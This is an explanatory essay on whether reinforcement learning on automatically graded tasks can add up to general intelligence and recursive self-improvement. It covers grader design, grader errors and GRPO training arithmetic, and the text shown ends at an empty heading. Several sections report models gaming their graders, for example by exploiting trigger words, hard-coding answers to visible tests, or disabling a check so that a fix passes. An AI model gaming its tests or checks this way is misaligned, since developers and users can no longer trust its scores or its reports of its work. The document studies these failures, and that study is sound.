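# Recursive self-improvement through verifiable tasks: can specialised skills add up to general intelligence?

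## The argument and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more with the next round. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

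*Recursive Self-Improvement*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum (a site for research on making AI safe), distinguishes recursive self-improvement from the ordinary kind. An agent that improves its own ability to make improvements should make larger gains at each step, whereas ordinary self-improvement just adds one gain after another. By that standard, human progress has so far been ordinary, because each generation inherits more knowledge and better tools but has the same brain people had fifty thousand years ago.

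Good started from a machine that already outdoes people at everything, and did not say how anyone would build one. Some forecasters now fill that gap by arguing that an AI will improve at any task it can practise and have graded automatically, that enough such skills amount to general intelligence, and that the resulting system can then work on AI. People who expect this soon do not always spell out the steps. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, which introduces a recorded conversation with the researcher Abram Demski, a sceptic reports that Demski gave about a 50% chance of fast, unbounded, self-improving general intelligence by 2029. The sceptic also reports having often asked confident forecasters to explain their reasoning step by step, mostly without success.

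### How a language model practises

A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that produces text one small piece at a time. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network processes an enormous quantity of text and assigns probabilities to what might come next at each point. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. After enough of this, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including computer code. But it has learned to imitate what people wrote, mistakes included.

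In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model makes attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For example, the task might be to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. A developer adds a few tests. Given 3, 9 and 4, the function must return 4. Given 7, 7 and 2, it must return 2, because repeated numbers count once. The model writes sixteen attempts, which differ because it picks each piece of text partly by chance, and a program runs them all against the tests. Suppose four pass and score 1, and twelve fail and score 0. The training procedure adjusts the network to make the four passing attempts more likely and the twelve failing ones less likely, then repeats the process for thousands of other problems. No one shows the model a correct solution during this stage.

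The grader is the program that scores the attempts. It is also called a verifier when, as here, it checks correctness. An environment is a task packaged for practice, with a goal, a setting to act in and a way of scoring. Here, those are the problem, the place where the code runs and the grader. A verifiable task is one whose attempts a machine can score reliably. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is reinforcement learning on such tasks, where the score comes from an automatic check of correctness.

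In one published system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the model also invents the programming problems. A program that executes code checks that each problem is valid, and then checks the answer. The paper's abstract, which appears in the investment firm Amplify Partners' essay *Self-play and autocurricula in the age of agents*, reports better results in coding and mathematics than comparable systems that had practised on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people. The practice used no outside data, though the underlying model had already been pre-trained on human text. Amplify Partners call the mathematics results impressive but say that nothing near industrial scale and reliability has yet appeared.

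Many tasks people give a language model can't be checked by running a test. For these, developers train a second model, called a reward model, on human preferences and use it to score answers that have no single correct form. In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out that a reward model gives high scores to the sort of answers raters tend to like, which is only a proxy for solving the problem. If training against it goes on too long, the language model finds answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Karpathy added that nobody had yet convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale, because it is hard to find an equivalent of winning a game. There is no obvious objective score for a summary of an article, for example.

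### The four premises

With those terms in hand, the argument comes to this:

1. A self-grading signal on a task is enough for a model to improve at that task.
2. Such signals exist, or people can build them, for most of the tasks that matter.
3. Skills gained this way accumulate into general capability.
4. AI research is among those tasks, so the process feeds itself.

Premise 1 needs conditions, two of which appear in *Matthew Khoriaty's Shortform*, a series of brief posts on the forum LessWrong. Reinforcement learning should work on any task with a signal for success or failure, as long as the signal is not too noisy and the model sometimes succeeds. In the programming example, if all sixteen attempts fail, they all score the same, so training has no basis for reinforcing one over another. If the tests pass and fail at random, training reinforces wrong attempts about as often as right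 ones. The researcher Jason Wei makes a bolder claim, called "verifier's law", that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check.

Premise 2 can be hard to satisfy even where a signal exists, as Khoriaty's own suggestion shows. He suggested training a model to write forum posts, with readers' upvotes as the score. A reply pointed out that readers vote partly on an author's history, so the score does not reflect the post alone, and that a forum would ban the model for its bad early posts before it had collected enough votes to learn from. A model could do the grading instead, but that helps only to the extent that judging an answer is easier than writing one. The difference between how well a system can judge answers and how well it can produce them is called the generation-verification gap.

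Premise 4 contains two claims. The first is that AI research is a task, or a bundle of tasks, with usable graders. Parts of it, such as making training code run faster, resemble the programming example. Other parts call for research judgement, the ability to choose which problems, experiments and results deserve attention, and a grader for that is much harder to imagine. The second claim is that getting better at AI research makes further improvement faster. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a group at Google DeepMind, describe the mechanism in *From AGI to ASI*: AI speeds up research, the research yields faster or more capable systems and allows more of them to run, and these speed up research again. If the growth rate itself rises with the level already reached, growth becomes hyperbolic and, in theory, reaches infinity at a finite date. They add that real systems meet friction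 long before then, which turns the curve into an S, and that nobody knows where the friction sets in for AI research. Even with such a loop, progress slows down if each improvement is harder to find than the last by a wide enough margin.

Of the four premises, premise 3 could fail without defeating the whole argument, though the argument would then depend more heavily on premise 4. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* describes how this could happen. If today's methods generalise badly, a model that practises AI research might get good at AI research and little else, but that narrow skill might still be enough to discover a different kind of AI that does generalise. Ruthenis doubted that this was near, arguing that reinforcement learning on mathematics had so far produced nothing conceptually new.

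### Two readings of premise 3

"Skills accumulate into general capability" can mean two quite different things.

On the coverage reading, a system is general for practical purposes once it has trained on enough tasks. Coverage is the share of the tasks that matter on which the system has been directly trained. The system gains each skill through practice, so it can do accounts because it has practised them. Defenders of this reading would have to show that graders can reach nearly all of the valuable tasks, that each new task costs little enough to add, and that new skills do not damage old ones. They would also have to show that the list of valuable tasks stays fixed, or that developers can extend it faster than new ones appear. Since real jobs combine many tasks, they would also have to show that a system competent at each task can do the whole job.

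The transfer reading holds that training a model on many tasks also improves it at tasks it did not practise, an effect called transfer. One measure of this is the transfer ratio, which is the gain on a task from practising something else divided by the gain from practising that task directly. Suppose a model scores 40% on spreadsheet problems, and that practising spreadsheets would raise its score to 60% while practising programming would raise it to 46%. The ratio is then 6 divided by 20, or 0.3. Defenders of this reading would have to show ratios well above zero on tasks that look unlike the practised ones, and preferably ratios that rise as the number of practised tasks grows. They would also have to rule out the possibility that the model already had the ability from pre-training and that practice only made it use that ability more readily or more carefully.

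A little arithmetic connects the two. Let c be coverage and r the average transfer ratio on everything outside it, and suppose for simplicity that direct practice would add the same amount to every task. The share of the possible gain that the system gets is then

c + (1 − c) × r.

A developer with coverage of 30% gets 37% of the gain if the ratio is 0.1, and 72% if it is 0.6. To reach 90% of the gain, the developer needs to train directly on about 89% of tasks at a ratio of 0.1, and on 75% at a ratio of 0.6. The need for coverage disappears only as the ratio approaches 0.9. Most real positions combine direct training with some transfer to other tasks, and the question is how much of the gain each must supply. The laboratories' behaviour is some evidence of what they expect. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that they build in skills one by one and infers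 that they are counting on coverage.

### An exchange from 2023

An early and unusually clear version of the dispute appeared in the comments on a blog post. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that society should go ahead with it. *AI risks* (2023), a blog post from the same debate, lists the replies made at the time, the longest of them by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. When that reply appeared on LessWrong, a commenter said that a lot of future progress might come from self-play, in which a program practises against itself, as the best Go programs do, and is scored by the result of each game. Peter Twieg asked how that could work outside games, and which open-ended problem has a clear and immediate score and would make a system more general rather than just better at that problem.

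The answer was to take the large stock of existing software that runs and has tests, and cut small problems out of it, such as making a function faster, making code smaller, fixing a bug without changing anything else, or finding an input on which two functions disagree. The score comes from running time, code size and whether the outputs match. The commenter expected this to lead to an AI that could do engineering in general, wherever feedback is fast or a simulation is good enough. The commenter estimated that turning a field of engineering into a game of this kind would have an 80% chance of producing superhuman ability in that field, an 18% chance of matching the best humans, and a 2% chance of changing nothing. The commenter expected much less from recursive self-improvement, predicting that it would make an early general AI between 1.5 and 5 times faster, mainly through better use of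 its chips. Someone can therefore be very confident in premises 1 and 2 without having to expect an explosion.

Twieg replied that if a laboratory connected a model like GPT-4 to a chess program and trained it on the results, the model would become very good at chess but would not do better on the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam. Twieg allowed that training on a hundred different games might do more, but said researchers had been trying to build general game players for about a decade with little success. The other side said those attempts were weak evidence, since only a few companies had ever had the money to work at the scale that matters.

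Twieg's opponents also proposed rewarding generality in the score. A design that plays 100 games and then does extremely well at the 101st on its first try would earn far more points than one that does not. In the full scheme, described in a companion thread, people assemble a large set of automatically graded tasks, hard enough that even the best humans fall short of the top score. The scoring gives heavy weight to tasks that the system has never seen and that combine several fields. One of the tasks is to design a better AI for the same test.

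A score that rewards transfer gives the search a target, but it does not show that any design within reach would score well. The 101st game is also unseen only the first time it is used. If developers keep choosing between designs by their results on it, they are in effect training on it and need a new unseen game.

In the companion thread, the scheme's own author raised another difficulty. Once a system has solved every task in the set, its scores can't show whether a new design is better, so improvement stops. The author expected this to happen somewhat above human ability. An opponent replied that human researchers deal with this all the time by inventing harder tasks, so an AI that could do a researcher's job could do the same. The author used "write the next AI" to mean searching for designs that score well on a fixed test, while the opponent meant everything a human researcher does,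 including choosing the test. Premise 4 is far easier to defend in the author's sense because it is a much weaker claim.

Twieg's best-known example in the thread was that nobody could train a model to write a better version of *The Winds of Winter*, George R. R. Martin's long-awaited fantasy novel, than Martin himself, because no procedure exists to score each draft. The two sides agreed on this more than their tone suggests, since the commenter who proposed the software tasks had already said that judging whether a book is good costs too much and takes too long to serve as a training signal. They disagreed about whether this matters. Twieg's opponents argued that a machine able to do all the industrial, construction, driving, logistics and software work needed to copy and improve itself was general even if it wrote bad novels, and that asking for more was moving the goalposts. Twieg denied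 that the disagreement was about the definition and returned to the examples of chess and the LSAT.

I think both were partly right.

Experiments can test the opponents' claim about chess, which is a prediction about transfer, but not their claim about the novel, which depends on what counts as general. Twieg also doubted that practice of this kind could work for mathematics. Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems have since constructed a proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. This shows that mathematics is within reach, but it is weak evidence about chess and the LSAT, because mathematics is one of the subjects that laboratories have had their systems practise most.

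### What "general" means

The best-known definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is OpenAI's: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording still leaves room for disagreement. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disputed policy writer Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 already met the definition.

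OpenAI's definition concerns only what a system can do, so a system could meet it through coverage alone, with a transfer ratio near zero. From here on, "general intelligence" and "general capability" both mean the ability to do most economically valuable intellectual work at least as well as the people who now do it, however the system acquired that ability. Physical work is excluded unless otherwise stated. "Transfer" means a system's ability to handle tasks it was not trained on. A system can have a good deal of general capability without much transfer, or the reverse.

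## Deciding whether a task can be graded automatically

Premise 2 holds that automatic graders exist, or that people can build them, for most of the tasks that matter. A developer choosing what to train a model on meets that premise one task at a time. A useful checklist comes from Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, who names five properties that make a task easy to train on:

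- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: a grader can check a solution in a few seconds.
- Scale: a grader can check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the score follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: the grader can rank many solutions to one problem instead of just passing or failing them.

Most benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) lack the last property, but Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a graded score. That average can rank models, but it can't distinguish between two failed attempts at the same problem.

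Wei also gives a stronger version of the "verifier's law" than the one about ease of training: AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. Wei expects this within a few years for tasks with all five properties. The evidence is that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade had the first four properties, and AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But Wei also says that a benchmark without those properties would have trouble becoming popular, so the evidence includes few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The law is also hard to disprove, because anyone can say that a task AI fails to solve has no solution.

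In a November 2025 passage that Willison (2025) reproduces on a programming blog, Karpathy asks how far an AI can "practice" a task and gives three requirements. The environment must be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Wei's list does not include resetting. A model can restore a program to its original state after a failed repair, but it cannot return a failed negotiation with a supplier to its starting point, because the supplier remembers the last offer.

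### Why checking is often easier than solving

Solving a task usually requires a search that checking the answer does not. Filling in a sudoku takes many trials, but anyone can confirm a finished grid by checking its rows, columns and boxes. Wei's larger example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, but a layperson can quickly see whether it works.

Checking an answer is not always faster than producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

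Preparing an answer key or test suite in advance can make checking much easier. Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that without a key, checking the bare answer to a competition maths problem is almost as hard as solving it, because the answer reveals little about how anyone reached it. With the key, a program only has to compare two short expressions. Test suites similarly save people from reading each program for mistakes.

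An answer key exists only for a problem that someone has already solved, so it can help train a model but can't grade the first solution to an open problem. A proof checker such as Lean can grade a new solution if it is written as a formal proof, because it can confirm each step of a proof nobody has seen before. However, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, notes that Lean certifies only the formal statement. A person still has to make sure that this statement expresses the intended problem.

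### Wentworth's objection

The researcher John Wentworth objects to making a general rule out of such examples. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth traces the intuition that checking is easier than solving to a question in computer science, whether P equals NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of them are hard to solve. But that belief supports only the narrower claim that checking is easier than solving among problems whose solutions are easy to check.

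Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop instead of running forever. Writing one is easy, since a program can just print a word and end. But no procedure can correctly check, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Several people who replied accepted the example but doubted that it mattered. One compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If someone brings a pile so close to six inches that nobody can tell, the customer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, a customer who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for one that obviously does. Another commenter wanted the programmer to supply a proof with the program, and would reject any proof that was too hard to check. Supplying a proof can make checking much easier. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes, but confirming that a number is the product of two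 large primes is very hard unless whoever made it also supplies the primes.

Commenters then discussed whether the difficulty depends on an adversary, someone looking for inputs that will fool the checker. One who defended the post thought that it typically does, but said that the adversary may be implicit. Asking for another attempt then helps little, because the next one may fool the checker too. On this view, writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. The other side replied that a checker can be useful without catching everything, and that a specific flaw is usually easy to confirm once a person or another AI points it out. Another commenter objected that finding one flaw after another never establishes that none are left.

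Reinforcement learning puts adversarial pressure on the grader even if nobody intends to cheat, because it also reinforces attempts that score well only because of a flaw in the grader. Spot checks that limit most human fraud may therefore be too weak for training. But the developer chooses the tasks and can require answers in a form that is easy to check, as the commenter with the sand suggested. Wentworth's argument shows that a good grader isn't guaranteed for every task, but it doesn't settle how many valuable tasks have one.

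### Five tasks against the checklist

Here is how Wei's conditions apply to five tasks, assuming the maths problem comes with an answer key and the bug fix comes with tests.

| Task | Agreed truth | Fast | Many at once | Low noise | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly; unusual notation can cause errors | No; right or wrong |
| Bug fix | Mostly; people agree about the bug, less about what makes a good fix | Yes, seconds to minutes | Yes | Depends on the tests | Partly; share of tests passed |
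| Drug hypothesis | Yes, once people define what counts as a benefit | No; years | No; each trial needs patients | Fair, in a large trial | Yes; size of the effect |
| Business negotiation | Partly; the price is clear, the value of goodwill is not | No; days to months | Not with real people | Poor; much depends on luck and the other side | Yes; the price |
| Novel | No | No; hours of reading | Not with human readers | Poor; readers disagree | Partly; readers can rank drafts |

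The tasks that fail need different remedies, so counting the yeses would be misleading. The drug hypothesis has a true answer, but finding it takes years. A laboratory test on cells is faster, but a drug can pass it and still fail in patients. The negotiation yields a price, but the price doesn't reflect whether the supplier will want to deal again, and a simulated supplier is good practice only if it behaves like a real one. More or faster readers would not agree on the novel's quality, so a developer has to rely on reward models or written marking schemes. A developer can build a quick grader for each of these tasks, but it will grade something other than the task.

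### How graders go wrong

Researchers have found many faults even in graders for maths and bug fixes, which look safer by comparison. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a maths grader as a program that extracts a piece of text, tidies it up and compares it with a reference. Such a grader may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used maths graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The rejected answers were false negatives, meaning correct answers marked wrong. Graders can also produce false positives by accepting wrong answers. One accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, because it tolerates any error below a fixed proportion of the answer.

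The damage depends on whether a model can learn to trigger the error. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong attempts and rejects 20% of correct ones, purely at random. Correct attempts then score 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the difference that training relies on shrinks from 1 to 0.7. In general, the difference is

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate).

In theory, the speed of learning is proportional to J, so learning stops when J is zero and goes backwards when J is negative. Gupta and Joshi report that code-writing experiments broadly agree with this, although false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. In a maths experiment, researchers reversed the scores on 40% of the questions, and the model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard test, against 75.85% with clean scores. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%. In *An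 Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that models trained with error rates of up to 20% scored within about one percentage point of those trained on clean scores on a code-writing benchmark, though their confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

Errors that a model can reliably trigger are much worse. In one experiment in the survey, the grader for a set of arithmetic tasks accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". After training, the model got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% after training with a clean grader. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Models can also learn to exploit faults that nobody planted. When the grader was a language model that tended to approve any answer with a thoughtful-sounding opening, about 94% of outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:".

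Wei's low-noise condition therefore needs to account for which errors a grader makes, as well as how many. A grader that errs at random on a fifth of attempts may be good enough for training, while one that errs only on a single odd phrase may ruin it. This also makes it harder to choose between types of grader. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based maths graders often reject correct answers, especially as the model in training gets stronger. It also reports that language-model graders were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit during training.

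The usual problem with grading code automatically is that the tests leave some behaviour unchecked. The best-studied example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already fixed. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, and writes a fix without seeing the tests. A program then checks that the failing tests now pass and that the tests which passed before still do.

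Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined fixes from three AI tools that had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark ran only the test files that the human developers had changed when making their own repair. When the researchers ran all of the projects' tests, 7.8% of the accepted fixes failed. They then had a language model write new tests to distinguish each AI fix from the human one, and found different behaviour in 29.6% of cases. Because a fix can behave differently and still be correct, they inspected 77 of these by hand, and judged 28.6% to be certainly incorrect. From this they estimate that about 11% of all accepted fixes were wrong. One incorrect fix was for a geometry program that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates under a particular setting. The fix switched off the check under that setting, so the program would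 accept a point that did have an imaginary coordinate.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes mostly the opposite fault, tests that are unfairly strict. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 tries and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned. The two studies are compatible because OpenAI looked at problems that models kept failing, where overly strict tests would be more common, while Wang and colleagues looked at fixes that had passed, where lenient tests would show up.

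Programs can also exploit lenient tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack in which a program repeatedly searched for fixes that were known to be wrong but still passed. It found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database, with visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. Nearly every agent got almost full marks on the visible tests, but they scored lower on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some. One agent, asked for a compiler, wrote 2,900 lines that just looked up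 the answers to the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as exploitation of the score, which is too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of exploitation, because an honest attempt can also have bugs. The paper counts a solution as exploitation only if the solution copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them. The distinction matters less to a developer deciding whether to trust a test suite, because the score is too high either way. Unclear instructions seem to make deliberate exploitation more likely. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports far more of it on ambiguous programming problems than on clear ones, although only nine problems were ambiguous.

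### What project maintainers accept

A fix can pass good tests and still be of little use to the people who asked for it. The clearest evidence is in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and the project's maintainers decide which ones to merge.

METR recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests. METR included the other 31 to see whether the tests had rejected good work, and found only one task where they had.

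Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR used that figure as the baseline, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic ones, a large drop given that the models had passed the tests on only about 56% of the tasks.

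Some of the rejected fixes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or failed to solve the problem. METR got much the same result when it also counted fixes that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable, so last-minute objections about style don't fully explain it. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly over time than the automatic ones, but the evidence for this is weak and mostly disappears when the comparison includes only the leading model at each date.

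One limit of the study is that the models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Another is that current models have long overtaken the newest one tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work, and thinks that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The finding is more relevant to the grader than to the models' abilities. If a developer trained a model on those tests alone, the score would not favour code that a maintainer would want to keep.

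One remedy is to build the maintainers' standards into the grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Cognition did this with more than 20 open-source developers, who wrote 150 tasks. Besides running ordinary tests, the grader limits how much of the code a fix may change, checks that any tests the model writes would have caught the original fault, and uses a language model to judge style. A fix scores zero if it has any flaw that would make a maintainer reject it. In June 2026 the best model scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

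FrontierCode shows that automatic grading can assess much more than whether code works. But each task took over 40 hours to build, or more than 6,000 hours for the whole set. A language model grades the style, and models in training have learned to exploit graders of this kind.

### How a builder finds the faults

The best time to find a flaw in a grader is before training starts. Lu and colleagues had each task's creator act as a lazy or dishonest programmer and try to pass with a wrong solution. The creator also wrote a correct solution that differed from the reference, to see whether the grader would reject it. Builders can automate parts of this testing. The method in *SWE-ABS* (2026) generates plausible but wrong fixes that pass the existing tests, then adds tests that catch them. For maths, a program can generate variants of a correct answer, and the grader should accept those that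 keep its meaning and reject those that change it.

Hidden tests can reveal exploitation during training if the developer keeps them out of the training score. Otherwise the model is trained against them too. Hidden tests can also leak. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem text for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, so this material was evidently in the models' training data.

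Automatic checks miss things, so people also have to read a sample. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI describes its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the newer benchmark it had recommended as the replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. An audit that relies mainly on agents may therefore miss lenient tests, which a model can exploit.

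The sample should include attempts that scored well, since only those can contain false positives. A small sample can miss rare errors. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong in 100 randomly chosen passing attempts, the true error rate could still be about 3%, and training can make a rare trick common. The audit also needs to be repeated as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

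## Practising one graded task until the model improves

Even an excellent grader gives the model only a score. Under Premise 1, that score is enough for the model to improve at a task. The details of the training method explain why this often works and when it can't.

### One round of practice

As *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes, most developers now run RLVR with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts and the grader scores them. The training procedure then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group as a whole. This number is called the advantage:

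A = (r − m) / (s + ε)

Here r is the attempt's score, m is the group's average score, s is the standard deviation of the group's scores (how widely they spread around the average), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The procedure adjusts the network to make every piece of text in the correct attempts more likely and every piece in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. It usually limits how far one update can move any probability, because the attempts came from the model before the update. Then the model makes new attempts and the cycle repeats.

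The advantages depend on how many of the eight attempts succeed:

| Correct attempts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

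The method gives every piece of text in an attempt the same advantage, so if a model makes a mistake, notices it and still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake too. Training needs many attempts to separate the useful steps from the rest, because a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt is.

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters, to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. They removed one condition from each of a set of true theorems and kept 4,707 of the resulting false statements. A short program for each statement checked the model's answer. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of these programs' verdicts and agreed with 97.7%. The model first imitated worked counterexamples,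 then practised for about nine hours on one consumer graphics card, with four attempts per problem. On 201 problems it had not practised, its first-attempt success rate rose from 30% to 35% after imitation and to 50% after practice.

The same experiment shows how much the design of the score matters. The model recognised 27% of true theorems at first, but none after it was trained to imitate only counterexamples. Practice with a pass-or-fail score then raised the share to 65%, compared with 34% when the score gave partial credit for examples that met only some of the conditions. The two versions of the model were equally good at finding counterexamples.

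### Keeping the tasks within reach

If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a problem, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

When the model succeeds on 50% of its attempts, about 99% of groups of eight attempts are useful. That falls to 8% at a success rate of 1%, and to less than 1% at a success rate of 0.1%. A developer can use bigger groups, but at a 1% success rate, even a group of 64 is useful less than half the time and takes eight times the computing. Training therefore requires both a signal and a model that sometimes succeeds. As the model improves, problems it once learned from become too easy.

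Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, recommend keeping the problems that a model fails on its first attempt but solves within several, and periodically retesting the pool. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a detailed version of this method. They give the model up to 256 attempts at each problem and sort the problems into five levels by how many attempts the first success takes, from "easy" (one attempt) to "beyond" (no success in 256). If most problems are in the hardest level, they mix in easier ones so that enough attempts succeed. Later rounds shift towards harder problems.

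Sorting works only while suitable problems remain, so some systems create their own. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, described in the first section, invents programming problems. Its model gets a larger reward for proposing problems it solves less often, but no reward for problems it always or never solves. A program runs the code to find the right answer, so the answer key stays accurate as the problems get harder.

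R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has no such program to check answers. One copy of a model writes maths questions and is rewarded most when a second copy's answers are about evenly split. The second copy's most common answer to each question then serves as the answer key. This works if the wrong answers are scattered. A model that is right 40% of the time, and never gives the same wrong answer more than 10% of the time, will usually produce a correct key. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the key will usually be wrong, and practice will reinforce the mistake. Harder questions produce more cases like this. Over three rounds, the share of correct keys in R-Zero fell from 79% to 63%. The wrong keys tend to reflect errors the model already makes, so they push it in a consistent direction.

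### How much noise practice can stand

Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, gives a general condition for this kind of loop to improve a model. Let F be the model's ability on some set of tasks. Training tries to move the model's adjustable numbers in the direction that raises F fastest, but it has to estimate that direction from a limited number of attempts and an imperfect grader. The expected gain from one update is roughly

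η|∇F|² − (η²/2) Tr(HΣ).

The symbol η is the size of the step, and |∇F|² measures how steeply ability rises in the best direction. Σ describes the combined noise from generating attempts and grading them, and H describes how sharply the slope bends, which determines how much a step in a slightly wrong direction costs. The first term is progress and the second is damage. Chojecki's "variance inequality" says that some range of step sizes gives a positive expected gain whenever

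Tr(HΣ) < c|∇F|²,

where c is a constant that depends on the curvature.

In the approximate formula, suppose |∇F|² is 1 and the noise term Tr(HΣ) is 4. The best step size is then 0.25, which gives a gain of 0.125. If the noise term rises to 400, the best step size falls to 0.0025 and the gain to 0.00125. A hundred times as much noise makes progress a hundred times slower, but doesn't stop it. A developer can reduce the noise by averaging over more attempts or by improving the grader. On problems the model almost never solves, however, the slope is close to zero, so even a little noise outweighs it.

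The derivation assumes the errors average out to zero. The exploitable graders in the previous section break that assumption, because their errors all favour the same trick. Averaging over more attempts then only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. Chojecki ran no experiments, and the inequality is close to a standard result about learning from noisy estimates. The inequality is most useful for separating random noise, which a developer can overcome by spending more on computing, from consistent bias, which remains however much they spend.

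### New ability, or more reliable use of the old

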